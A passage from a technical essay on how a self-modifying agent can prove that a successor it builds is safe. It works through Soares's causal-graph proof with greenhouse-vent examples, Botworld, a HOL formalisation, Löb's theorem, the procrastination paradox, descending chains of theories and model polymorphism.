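Soares shows that a suitable proof exists whenever T proves the four premises, but this does not guarantee that the parent will build anything. The parent's suggester still has to propose the action and find the proof, and it may propose something else first.

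The proof also cannot rank successors. Suppose two controllers have the same verifier and fallback, but one has the suggester that finds the plan worth 0.8 and the other has a broken suggester that always returns an error. The first controller is worth 0.72 and the second 0.54, but the parent's proof is the same for both because it never refers to the successor's suggester. To prove that the first is better, the parent would need a lower bound on its value that exceeds an upper bound on the second's, and the four premises supply only lower bounds.

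Ordinary planning methods identify the best policy, but they have to consider every possible history. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) work through an example of a two-stage medical treatment in a causal graph. A doctor examines a patient, chooses a first treatment, examines the patient again and chooses a second, aiming to maximize the patient's days of abstinence over the following 12 months. Each examination has two possible results and each stage has two possible treatments, so there are 8 possible histories before the second choice and 16 combinations of a history with a second treatment.

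Backward induction from the values of all 16 combinations shows that the best policy is behavioural therapy followed by therapy combined with medication. The calculation justifies preferring this policy because it covers every alternative, but a parent cannot use it on a successor more capable than itself.

A smaller example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that a parent may be allowed to approve a successor much worse than one it would prefer. An agent makes two observations, the first of which is as random as a coin toss. Its reward is 1 if its final action differs from the first observation and 0 if it matches. A policy that can respond to the first observation gets 1 every time, while one that can respond only to the second can only average 0.5. If the parent's fallback were worth 0.5, the parent could approve a successor that can't see the first observation, even though adding an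 arrow from that observation to the successor's node would double the expected reward.

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another when it would not prefer to modify the other agent, given the opportunity and a particular set of possible modifications. A parent in Soares's graph can approve the controller with the broken suggester and still want to repair it, so its approval does not amount to trust in this sense.

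In the suggester-verifier design, the parent's own suggester can still favor some controllers over others. The programmers can have it test several controllers, rank them by rough estimates and propose the highest-ranked one that has a valid proof. The proof doesn't support the ranking, and the estimates may be wrong. But even if the parent ends up with the broken controller, it gets 0.54, more than the 0.50 it would have had without a controller.

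## When installing the successor can fail

Cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents competing for the node could stop the parent from installing its successor. Soares therefore drops the installation premise, which requires guaranteed success, and adds the risk of failure to the fallback premise.

### Comparing the fallbacks when installation is uncertain

The relaxed condition, formula 13 in Soares's report, is

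P_oa[A′ ≠ π′(O′)] · E_oa[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)] + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] · E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

When installation can fail, the sum of two terms must be at least the value of the parent's own fallback. The first term is the probability that installation fails, times the expected utility when it does. The second is the probability that it succeeds, times what the successor's fallback policy would achieve. The architecture and soundness premises stay the same.

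In the greenhouse, the vent controller's fallback was worth 0.54 and the parent's 0.50. Suppose a random fault in the chip sometimes makes loading fail, and the vents then jam shut, which is worth 0.10.

| Chance of failure | Bound the parent can prove | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.540 | 0.720 |
| 5% | 0.518 | 0.689 |
| 10% | 0.496 | 0.658 |

At a 5% failure rate, the bound is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.54 = 0.518, and the parent approves the controller. At 10%, the bound is below 0.50, and the parent can't approve it by this argument. The limit is a failure rate of 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. Because the controller will achieve 0.72 when it works, it would be worth installing at any failure rate up to about 35%, but the parent doesn't know that.

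The parent doesn't need to know the exact probability of failure or the exact utility after one. If it can prove only that the chance of failure is at most 5% and that utility never falls below 0, it still gets a lower bound on expected utility of 0.95 × 0.54 = 0.513. The damage from a failure can matter more than its probability. If a failed loading left the greenhouse at 0.49 instead of 0.10, the parent could approve a controller that failed 80% of the time.

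The condition gets harder to satisfy over successive generations. If a failed installation is worse than the parent's fallback, any chance of failure means the successor's fallback must be strictly better than the parent's. For example, if every handover has a 5% chance of failing, a failure is always worth 0.10, and the original agent's fallback is worth 0.50, then the first successor's fallback must be worth at least 0.521 and the second's at least 0.543. The sixteenth's would have to be worth more than 1, which is impossible if utilities run from 0 to 1. Only the risk that the handover adds counts, because a cosmic ray that is equally likely to strike the parent's own memory lowers both sides of the comparison.

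### A missing condition in the proof

To prove the target theorem from the relaxed condition, Soares first splits the parent's expected utility according to whether installation succeeds. His step 14 is

E_oa[U] = P_oa[A′ ≠ π′(O′)] · E_oa[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)] + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] · E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))].

The remaining steps follow the earlier proof, with the relaxed condition in place of the fallback premise.

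Soares justifies step 14 as a "simple expansion" on whether installation succeeds. But the last expectation averages over all the circumstances the parent might be in, including those where installation would have failed, instead of conditioning on success. The equation still holds if failures are unrelated to anything else that affects utility, as with the random chip fault, but otherwise it can be false.

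Soares doesn't consider the following counterexample. The greenhouse's water tank is empty, and the chance of a storm tonight is 0.5. A storm would fill the tank, for a utility of 1, but it would also cut the power and make the loading fail. Without a storm, the loading succeeds, the tank stays empty, and the utility is 0. The vents make no difference in either case.

The true expected utility of loading the controller is 0.5, the probability of a storm. Step 14 gives a different answer:

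- The failure term is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Forcing the vents to follow π′ does nothing to the weather, so E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))] is 0.5, and the success term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The total is 0.75.

The formula counts the storm's benefit in the failure term and part of it again in the success term, although installation never succeeds during a storm. Formula 13 has the same fault. Suppose the parent's fallback is to order a tanker of water, which guarantees a utility of 0.6. The relaxed condition holds because 0.75 ≥ 0.6, so the parent may load the controller and accept 0.5 instead of 0.6.

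The formula can also underestimate the controller's value. If the storm wrecked the greenhouse, so that utility was 0 in a storm and 1 otherwise, the formula would give 0.25, but the true value would still be 0.5. A parent with a fallback worth 0.4 would then wrongly reject the controller.

In general, let p be the probability of success. Let *a* be the expected utility of running the successor's policy in the circumstances where installation succeeds, and *b* what the same policy would have achieved in the circumstances where it fails. Step 14 overstates the expected utility by

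p(1 − p)(b − a).

This is small when failure is rare, but the parent's margin may be small too. In the vent example with a 5% failure rate, the bound exceeded the parent's fallback by only 0.018. If the chip fault is not random, it could be that half-open vents would have been worth 1 on exactly the nights when loading fails. They must then be worth about 0.516 on the other nights for the overall average to be 0.54. The correct bound is then 0.495, which is below the fallback, so the parent should not approve the controller on this argument.

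### Repairing the graph

The missing condition looks like a slip, because Soares includes it elsewhere. The proof by Fallenstein and Soares already allowed for failure. Besides the successor's ordinary observations, they included an error value ∗ for cases where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer simply makes an observation and acts on it. With this value included, the equation they assumed T could prove is

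EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)), summed over every o′.

Here P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown and EU′∗ is the expected utility if one happens. When Soares translates this into causal graphs, he defines the value of the successor's action as

EU′(o′, a′) := E_oa[U | A′ = π′(O′), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)],

which is conditional on successful installation. In the storm example this is 0 for every action, because success means there was no storm. The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as it should be.

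The translation's weights still need correcting. Soares defines P′(o′) as the probability of observing o′ given that installation succeeds. These probabilities already add up to 1, so including a nonzero P′(∗) takes the total above 1. P′(o′) should instead be the probability that installation succeeds *and* the successor observes o′. With the weights as printed, a 5% chance of jamming the vents would raise the controller's bound from 0.54 to 0.545.

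Combining the condition A′ = π′(O′) with the intervention do(A′ := a′) causes another problem. On the usual reading of the do-operator, the condition applies to the world after the intervention, where A′ is already set to a′. The condition can then hold only if π′ would have chosen a′ anyway, but the proof has to consider other actions to compare the successor's choice with its fallback.

An explicit variable for success solves this. Let L be 1 if the program loads and 0 if it doesn't, and put L upstream of the successor's node:

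A → L → A′ ← O′

The parent's action also has its direct arrow to A′, since it determines which program gets loaded. In the storm example, further arrows run from the storm to L and to the utility. When L = 1, the node follows π′. Setting A′ from outside doesn't change L, so the condition L = 1 makes sense alongside any action. The relaxed condition becomes

P_oa[L = 0] · E_oa[U | L = 0] + P_oa[L = 1] · E_oa[U | L = 1, do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

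For the storm, the left side is 0.5, and the parent correctly keeps its 0.6. The expected utility is now an ordinary average over the values of L. When L = 1, the node already follows π′, so forcing it to do so changes nothing, and the rest of the proof works as before.

The successor's own proofs must also be conditional on L = 1, because a successor that is running can reasonably take its own installation as given. Suppose half of all nights are stormy and the humidity sensor can't detect storms. Opening the vents fully is worth 0.9 in a storm, because rain reaches the plants, but only 0.3 on a calm night. Leaving them half open is always worth 0.5. Opening them fully averages 0.6 over all nights, so a verifier that compared the averages would accept it. But the controller only runs on calm nights, when opening the vents fully is worth 0.2 less than leaving them half open.

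The new variable also makes the chance of failure easier to estimate. Suppose a fault leaves the vents stuck half open on 10% of nights, whatever the humidity. In the earlier example, the air was dry 40% of the time, and the controller would have left the vents half open then anyway. Soares's definition counts dry nights with the fault as successes because the vents do what π′ prescribes. The chance of failure in formula 13 is therefore 6%, but the parent would need to know what the controller does in each kind of air to calculate it. The chance that L = 0 is 10% whatever the controller does.

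### Botworld

Soares and Fallenstein created *Botworld* as a small, fully specified world whose agents are part of the environment. *Exploring Botworld*, an introduction to version 1.1, describes it as a tool for finding where different agent designs run into trouble, not as a setting for programming competitions. In one of its games, two players' robots can each go after an easy target carrying something of low value, or jointly attack a robot carrying two valuable items. That robot's shield stops a single attack but not two at once.

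The world in *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) is a grid of cells, each either a wall or a square that can hold robots and items. In the source code, every robot has a frame, an inventory, a processor and a memory made up of registers. At each step a robot can move, lift or drop an item, inspect or destroy another robot, build a robot, or pass. Its processor then runs the program in its memory for a fixed number of ticks to choose the next command. A player's score is the total value of the items carried by the robots in the player's home square, so it can serve as a utility function.

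To build a robot, the builder needs exactly one frame and one processor, plus any registers it wants to include. It also specifies what the new robot's memory should contain, so it chooses the new robot's program. Several things can go wrong:

- If another robot reaches for one of the same parts during the same step, the build fails.
- If the program is too big for its register, the register ends up empty and the new robot runs no instructions.
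- A new robot has no shields, so others in its square can destroy it at the next step unless it moves away.

Failure in Botworld is probably often related to utility in other ways. For example, a rival that competes for a frame may also carry off valuable cargo. A robot that treated the failed build as an independent accident could then make the same mistake as the parent in the storm example.

A causal graph has a fixed set of variables, whereas Botworld's robots move around, appear and disappear. Soares deals with this by creating a node for every processor in every square at every time. The node contains the robot that uses this processor if the robot is there, and a null value otherwise. The graph has five kinds of node:

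| Node | What it represents | Where its arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| S | A square at the start of a step | The previous event in that square |
| R | A robot at the start of a step | The last tick of its previous computation |
| E | An event: the square partway through the step | The square, and robots there or in neighbouring squares |
| O | What a robot observes after the event | The event |
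| R′ | A robot after some number of ticks | At first, its observation and its earlier state; later, the previous tick |

The event nodes match a change in Botworld 1.1, which divides each step into a phase for the environment and a phase for the robots' computations. An event is the state of a square between the two phases.

Such a graph is very large even for a small game. A 10-by-10 grid, with five processors that run for 100 ticks per step over 20 steps, gives about a million R′ nodes. An agent that reasons by proof can work from the rules that define the graph instead of listing the nodes.

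A robot's programmable nodes include its own node at the next step, whether it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring square. They also include the node for another processor, if the robot can build a robot around it. A robot can therefore install a successor by rewriting its own program or by building a second robot.

To prove the installation premise for a new robot, the builder would have to know that nobody else will reach for the parts and that the program fits. Soares thinks the graph's structure is also suitable for proving the fallback premise, but he doesn't work through a game. The soundness premise is about formal theories, not the environment, so a simpler environment doesn't make it easier to prove.

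### An attempt to build the agents in HOL

Ramana Kumar and Benja Fallenstein used HOL, a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic, in their attempt at a suggester-verifier agent. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write formal proofs and checks every step. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had modelled formal verification systems inside such systems, and Fallenstein worried that working only on the mathematics could mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties were.

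They started with the problem of trusting proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, put a copy of HOL inside HOL. They wanted the outer system to be able to conclude that a statement is true from the fact that the inner system proves it. Their method has two parts:

1. Earlier work had established that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is an assignment of meanings to the system's symbols under which its axioms are true.
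2. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which the symbols of a given statement mean the same as they do in outer HOL, and proves that the meanings match.

If inner HOL proves a statement about addition, for instance, the statement is true in this model. Since "addition" means the same thing in both places, the statement is also true in outer HOL. HOL cannot prove its own soundness, so the outer system needs an extra assumption to reach this conclusion. The assumption used is that there exists a sufficiently large infinite set, of a kind that set theorists call a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

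MIRI reported that the most important unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one definition to apply to many types of object. For example, a single definition of length covers both lists of numbers and lists of lists. Fallenstein and Kumar had to give such a definition a separate meaning for each type the statement used it with, and to label objects by type so the program could distinguish these cases. They also implemented model polymorphism, a technique for trusting a series of replacements and not just one. They left building a self-modifying system for later.

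The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, supported the next stage. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $36,750 to implement toy agents that reason about modifying themselves. The goal was a Botworld robot that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same architecture, where "safe" could mean, for instance, that a particular robot survives. By January 2017, Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein had changed the goal to finding out how far existing theorem-proving technology was from making this possible, and improving that technology.

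Kumar and Fallenstein formalised Botworld in HOL as a function that takes the game's state and returns the next state. In their version, robots run programs written in CakeML, a language with a verified implementation. To represent choices that a robot might not make, they used a "state-with-hole", a description of the game in which the robot's action is left blank. Filling the blank with different actions shows what each would lead to, much as do(A := a) does in a causal graph.

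The verifier in this design compares the utilities of two histories, not expected utilities, and the game's rules involve no chance, so a finished version would not have tested formula 13. Formalising Soares's proof in HOL would probably have exposed the missing condition, because a proof assistant wouldn't accept step 14 as a general equation, but Kumar and Fallenstein didn't list such a formalisation among their results.

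Most of the agent remained unfinished. Its correctness proof had gaps, and both the library for model polymorphism and Candle, the self-verifying theorem prover that the project relied on, were incomplete. Each of the suggester's proofs involved a large number of definitions, so Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a second reflection library that treated as many of them as possible as axioms.

In an interview for Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar, by then at DeepMind, described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in HOL as a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require, but had not produced one. Kumar also suggested a different approach using MIRI's logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet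 proved or disproved.

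## Which proofs a parent can trust

The soundness premise requires the parent, which reasons in theory T, to trust proofs in the successor's theory T′. Soares uses it only once, on φ(o′, a′), the inequality that the successor's verifier checks before it allows action a′. T needs to prove □_T′ φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′) for every observation and action. For example, T must prove that if the controller's theory proves that shutting the vents in humid air is at least as good as leaving them half open, then it is.

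Löb's theorem rules out making T′ the same theory as T, which would be the obvious choice for an agent that rewrites itself because its standard of proof would never change.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

if T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

A theory T can therefore prove "if T proves this sentence, it is true" only for sentences that T already proves. To see why, let φ be the sentence that shutting the vents in humid air is at least as good as leaving them half open. φ is false, because shutting them is worth 0.1 and leaving them half open is worth 0.5. Suppose T proves □_T φ → φ. Using Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □_T L → φ.

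1. Suppose T has a proof of L. Then T proves □_T L → φ. T also proves □_T L, because checking a proof is mechanical. So T proves φ. All of this reasoning fits inside T, which gives T ⊢ □_T L → □_T φ.
2. By assumption, T ⊢ □_T φ → φ. Combining this with line 1 gives T ⊢ □_T L → φ.
3. The sentence in line 2 is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can check this proof of L, so T ⊢ □_T L.
5. Lines 2 and 4 give T ⊢ φ.

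The argument applies to any formula φ. If the soundness premise holds with T′ = T, then T proves φ(o′, a′) for every observation and action, so T proves that the successor's fallback is the worst of all possible policies, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. In the greenhouse example, T can also prove that 0.1 is less than 0.5, so T is inconsistent and its verifier would accept a proof of any statement.

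Restricting the premise to inequalities about expected utility wouldn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. The full premise fails even without the greenhouse example. If φ is 0 = 1, the premise amounts to T proving its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that.

Now suppose that the parent and successor both use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the premise, so step 3 of the derivation fails. The parent's resulting inability to approve the successor by this argument is called the Löbian obstacle.

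The parent can still rely on any proof it can check. If it has a ZFC proof that opening the vents in stages is at least as good as leaving them half open, it can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. But it can't vouch for the proofs its successor has yet to find, which it builds the successor to find. The same obstacle applies even to an agent that never changes its own code.

### The button

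A parent that simply assumes its successor's proofs are sound can go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares show how with an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code.

Pressing the button is worth 1 and is the fallback. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is at least as good as pressing. In the second case, it reasons, the proof is sound, so the button will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that waiting is worth 1 either way, which is at least as good as pressing now.

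The verifier accepts this, and the agent waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

The same reasoning would be harmless if there were a deadline. If the agent had ten days, then on the tenth day it could not leave the button to a later self and would have to press it, so its earlier selves would have been right to wait. Without a deadline, the agent can leave the button to a later self every day, so it never presses it.

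The example matters even though real machines don't run forever, because the agent has proved something false about its own future, and a verifier that accepts false theorems is unreliable for other decisions too. The argument also works without formal proofs, as long as the agent trusts its later self enough. Two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, one of them based on probabilities, failed because of versions of this argument.

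An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its later self's proofs are sound, so it can't justify waiting and falls back on pressing the button. Lacking that premise keeps the agent from waiting forever, but it also keeps a parent from installing a good vent controller. A remedy therefore has to let the parent trust the controller without letting the agent delay endlessly.

### Seven rewrites

Demski and colleagues turn to agents that choose by probabilities. Several other remedies keep the proofs and change the theories. The simplest gives the successor a weaker theory than the parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. A parent that uses T₇ can then prove the soundness premise for a successor that uses T₆, and the rest of the derivation still works. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the added assumption that a strongly inaccessible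 cardinal exists, the large infinite set that the HOL project also assumed.

If the greenhouse agent starts with T₇ on a Monday and rewrites itself every night, it reaches T₀ after seven rewrites, on the following Monday, and can't justify another in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would postpone the end by less than three years. Levels beyond all the finite ones don't remove the problem, because every descending sequence of levels still ends. The limit matters less in a game of known length, because the agent can start with enough levels, such as T₂₀ for a 20-step game.

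The successors also lose mathematical ability. Suppose the bottom theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, instead of ZFC. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules, and the player always wins eventually. For any particular height, PA can prove that every hydra of that height loses, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. Adding PA's own soundness schema makes the general theorem provable, so a successor one level down, with only PA, would lose it.

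### An endless chain of theories

To allow unlimited rewrites, each theory Tₙ in an endless sequence would have to support trust in the next, Tₙ₊₁. The most direct attempt defines Tₙ as PA plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This fails because all the theories have the same form, so raising every index by one would turn a proof of a contradiction in T₀ into a proof of one in T₁. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so it could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent.

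Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids this by putting a condition in front of the axiom. The construction comes from work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent),

where ψ(n) means that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, PA can confirm ψ(n) by decoding the number and looking. So if ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ does prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore can't show that the later theories all behave like the earlier ones, and the trick of raising every index no longer works.

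Fallenstein shows that the theories are consistent by first considering what would follow if ZFC were not:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
2. Going back one step, Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent". The theory before it adds the consistency of that one, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent.
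3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this becomes "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. Now suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and conclude that ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the later theories follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that it is. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would itself be inconsistent. The theories are also sound, because the only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is true.

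A suggester-verifier agent can trust its successor's theory on statements of the form "for every n, a checkable fact holds" if it can prove that the theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the vents never jam at any time t, and that a finite calculation can settle whether they jam at a given time. If the theorem were false, the vents would jam at some particular time, say t = 412. The calculation for t = 412 would then provide a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that they jam, which would contradict the theorem. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can also prove that the vents never jam.

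"The button will be pressed at some time" has a different form, because checking any single time can't refute it. A false proof of it therefore need not lead to a contradiction, and Tₙ gives no reason to believe such a proof. So an agent using this chain can't use the paradox's reasoning to justify endless delay.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier put the same kind of condition in front of the full soundness schema, so that an agent using one theory could trust the next theory on every statement. Their theories are consistent but prove the false statement that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Agents that use these theories never press the button, according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a write-up of a MIRI summer workshop. In effect, each agent expects the chain of trust to break later, when a descendant would have to press the button, but the chain never breaks.

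Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, set out how much trust such chains can carry. Here "endless chain" means an infinite sequence of theories that a program can list, where every theory is in fact sound for the statements in question:

| Each theory trusts the next on statements of the form | Does an endless chain exist? |
|---|---|
| For every x, a checkable fact holds | Yes |
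| For every x there is a y for which a checkable fact holds | Yes |
| For every x there is a y such that, for every z, a checkable fact holds | No |

The last row comes from earlier work by Pakhomov and Walsh. Łełyk and Walsh do construct chains at that level and above, but no program can list them, so a line of agents in which each computes its successor couldn't follow one.

Even at the lowest level, each successor in Fallenstein's chain has a slightly weaker theory than its parent, because Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and more. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past the finite. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories in the chain have the same ordinal.

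PA also can't prove that every parent in the chain can approve its successor, even when each one can. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, which implies that no program can list an infinite chain of consistent theories extending PA if PA proves that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

### Expected utility as a claim about finite sums

The chain supports trust in "for every" statements, while the successor's verifier checks comparisons of expected utility. A finite calculation settles each comparison if the causal graph is finite, its probabilities and utilities are fractions, and every policy in it is a program that halts. In that case, the chain applies directly. It is harder to apply when the future is unending, because an expected utility may depend on infinitely many time steps.

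Fallenstein and Soares deal with this by *discounting*, which gives later steps less weight. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility received at step t, between 0 and 1, and let the weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on add up to a finite total c. The target theorem becomes

Σ γ_t · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γ_t · EU(o, π_fb(o), t), summed over every t.

Write S_k(a) for the first k terms of the sum for action a, S_j(fb) for the first j terms of the sum for the fallback, and R_k for the total weight of all steps after the k-th. The target theorem is equivalent to this statement:

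for every k and j: S_k(a) + R_k ≥ S_j(fb).

The left side uses the proposed action's utility for the first k steps and the maximum utility of 1 at every later step. The right side uses the fallback's utility for the first j steps and 0 after that. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every k and j, because these substitutions can't lower the left side or raise the right. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every k and j, the original target theorem follows, because R_k shrinks towards zero and the partial sums approach the full sums as k and j grow.

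With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total c is 1:

| Steps counted | Weight counted | Remainder R_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | 1/1024 |

The remainder is c minus the weight already counted, so computing it doesn't require an infinite sum. If the weights, their total and the utility at each step are all computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for any given k and j. The target theorem is then the kind of statement that each theory in the chain can trust the next one to prove.

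If a target theorem is false, a program can find a counterexample. Suppose a proposed action yields 0.5 at every step and the fallback yields 0.6. The first three steps of the action contribute 0.4375 and the remaining steps can add at most 0.125, so the action is worth at most 0.5625. The first five steps of the fallback alone contribute 0.58125, which is more. If a successor's theory proved that the action was at least as good as the fallback, the theory would be inconsistent, because it could also prove the result of this calculation.

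The method depends on proving that one action is "at least as good" as another, rather than strictly better. A proof that an action is strictly better must show that there is a number of steps after which it is ahead by more than the remainder, and Fallenstein's chain doesn't let a parent trust proofs of such "there is" statements.

Discounting changes the button problem as well. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step from the moment it presses. Pressing now is worth 1, pressing at the next step is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting is worth at most 1/2, so no sound theory proves that it is at least as good as pressing now. The agent presses, but only because discounting makes it care when it presses. Weights with a finite total can't express complete indifference to time, and with the weights in the table, everything after the tenth step counts for less than 0.1%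 of the total. Slower discounting would give later steps more weight, but the remaining weight would still eventually become negligible.

Requiring a computable fraction at every step also restricts what the parent can believe about the world, because an average over infinitely many possible environments may not be a computable fraction. Fallenstein and Soares state that a result like the one they originally proved follows for discounted utilities, but they don't write out the details.

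### Model polymorphism

*Model polymorphism* lets a parent and its successor use the same written theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for some natural number, but its axioms don't settle which one. It has a weaker rule than full soundness: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. If a successor proves that the greenhouse will survive for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it will survive for κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the parent's conclusion differs slightly from what the successor proved.

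The rule is consistent for any value of κ. When κ is 0, the rule has no effect, and if the theory is true of the natural numbers with κ = n, it is also true of them with κ = n + 1. People reasoning outside the theory can therefore take κ to be as large as they like. It is much less clear what value an agent reasoning inside the theory should give κ, or why κ should appear in its goals.

Fallenstein and Kumar found another drawback when they implemented the technique in HOL. The large infinite set that justifies a single use of "if this is provable, it is true" can't justify another use inside the inner copy of HOL, so a system that replaces itself repeatedly needs more such sets. Their version of model polymorphism assumes an infinite hierarchy of them.

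### Copies and notebooks

Before MIRI's summer workshop, model polymorphism and a chain called the "consistency waterfall" had solved both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Neither solution satisfied the participants, so they looked for tests that would show what was still missing.

In the *imitation problem*, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could apparently save time by taking the same action. Agents in a chain can't do this, because they can trust a successor that uses the next theory but not a copy that uses their own. An agent with model polymorphism trusts a copy about future decisions but not about the present one.

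A commenter on the write-up objected that agents shouldn't be allowed to imitate so easily. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to shut the vents. The agent takes only safe actions, so it concludes that shutting the vents is safe, and shuts them. The same reasoning would justify any action the predictor named because, as in the button example, the agent is relying on work that nobody has done. The write-up's author responded by requiring that the copy made the decision without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of copies leads back to one that did.

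The *notebook problem* is about whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. An agent running out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it down. When it finds the note a week later, it can infer that it once had a proof, but under most of the designs discussed at the workshop it can't infer that the theorem is true. In Fallenstein's chain, an agent can trust the theories it will use later but not the ones it used earlier. If it used T₃ when it wrote the note and now uses T₁₀, it would have to trust a stronger theory than its own. T₁₀ can't prove that T₃ is consistent, because T₃'s theorems include the consistency of T₄, and so on down to T₁₀.

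Nik Weaver, a mathematician, proposed changing what the agent acts on instead of what it believes. The agent would act on a sentence φ if it had proved φ, or that φ is provable, or that it is provable that φ is provable, and so on. This solves the notebook problem, since a note just adds another "it is provable that". It doesn't solve the imitation problem. The agent knows that its copy must have had a proof with some number of these layers, but it can't tell how many by watching the copy, so it never gets a particular sentence to act on. The original Löbian obstacle also remains for Weaver's agent.

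Another test is whether an agent can leave its own code alone. Many proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would rather shut themselves down, because they can't prove that they will stay safe. Agents in a chain avoid this only by moving to the next theory each time they examine their own code. Model polymorphism passes the test, but Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit because the agent trusts its future self only for being later in time. In his view, the agent in effect still wants a modified successor and gets the modification from the passage of time.

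## Successors that maximise estimated expected utility

All these remedies for the Löbian obstacle keep the verifier, so the successor still acts only on proved inequalities. A maximiser uses no verifier and takes the action with the highest estimated expected utility.

A maximizer is easier to approve than a meliorizer if its ratings are exact expected utilities. Soares's parent needs the soundness premise to show that the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback. An exact maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, so its action is at least as good as the fallback as long as the fallback is among the actions it compares. The parent doesn't have to trust any proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

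An agent usually can't calculate expected utilities exactly. The suggester-verifier agent avoids calculating them by proving comparisons between them. A maximizer needs a number for every action, and a real machine would get most of those numbers from limited searches and rough simulations, so it maximizes an *estimate* of expected utility. The parent has to believe that the action with the highest estimate will be a good one, and this can be false even if the estimates are right on average.

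Suppose a vent controller has to choose among 50 plans. If it has sound proofs that all 50 are worth at least 0.5, it can choose any of them, for any reason, and be sure of at least 0.5, because how it chooses can't make the proved bounds false. Now suppose it has 50 estimates instead, each as likely to be too high as too low. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours overestimates, so that plan's estimate is probably too high.

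### The crude extension of 2013

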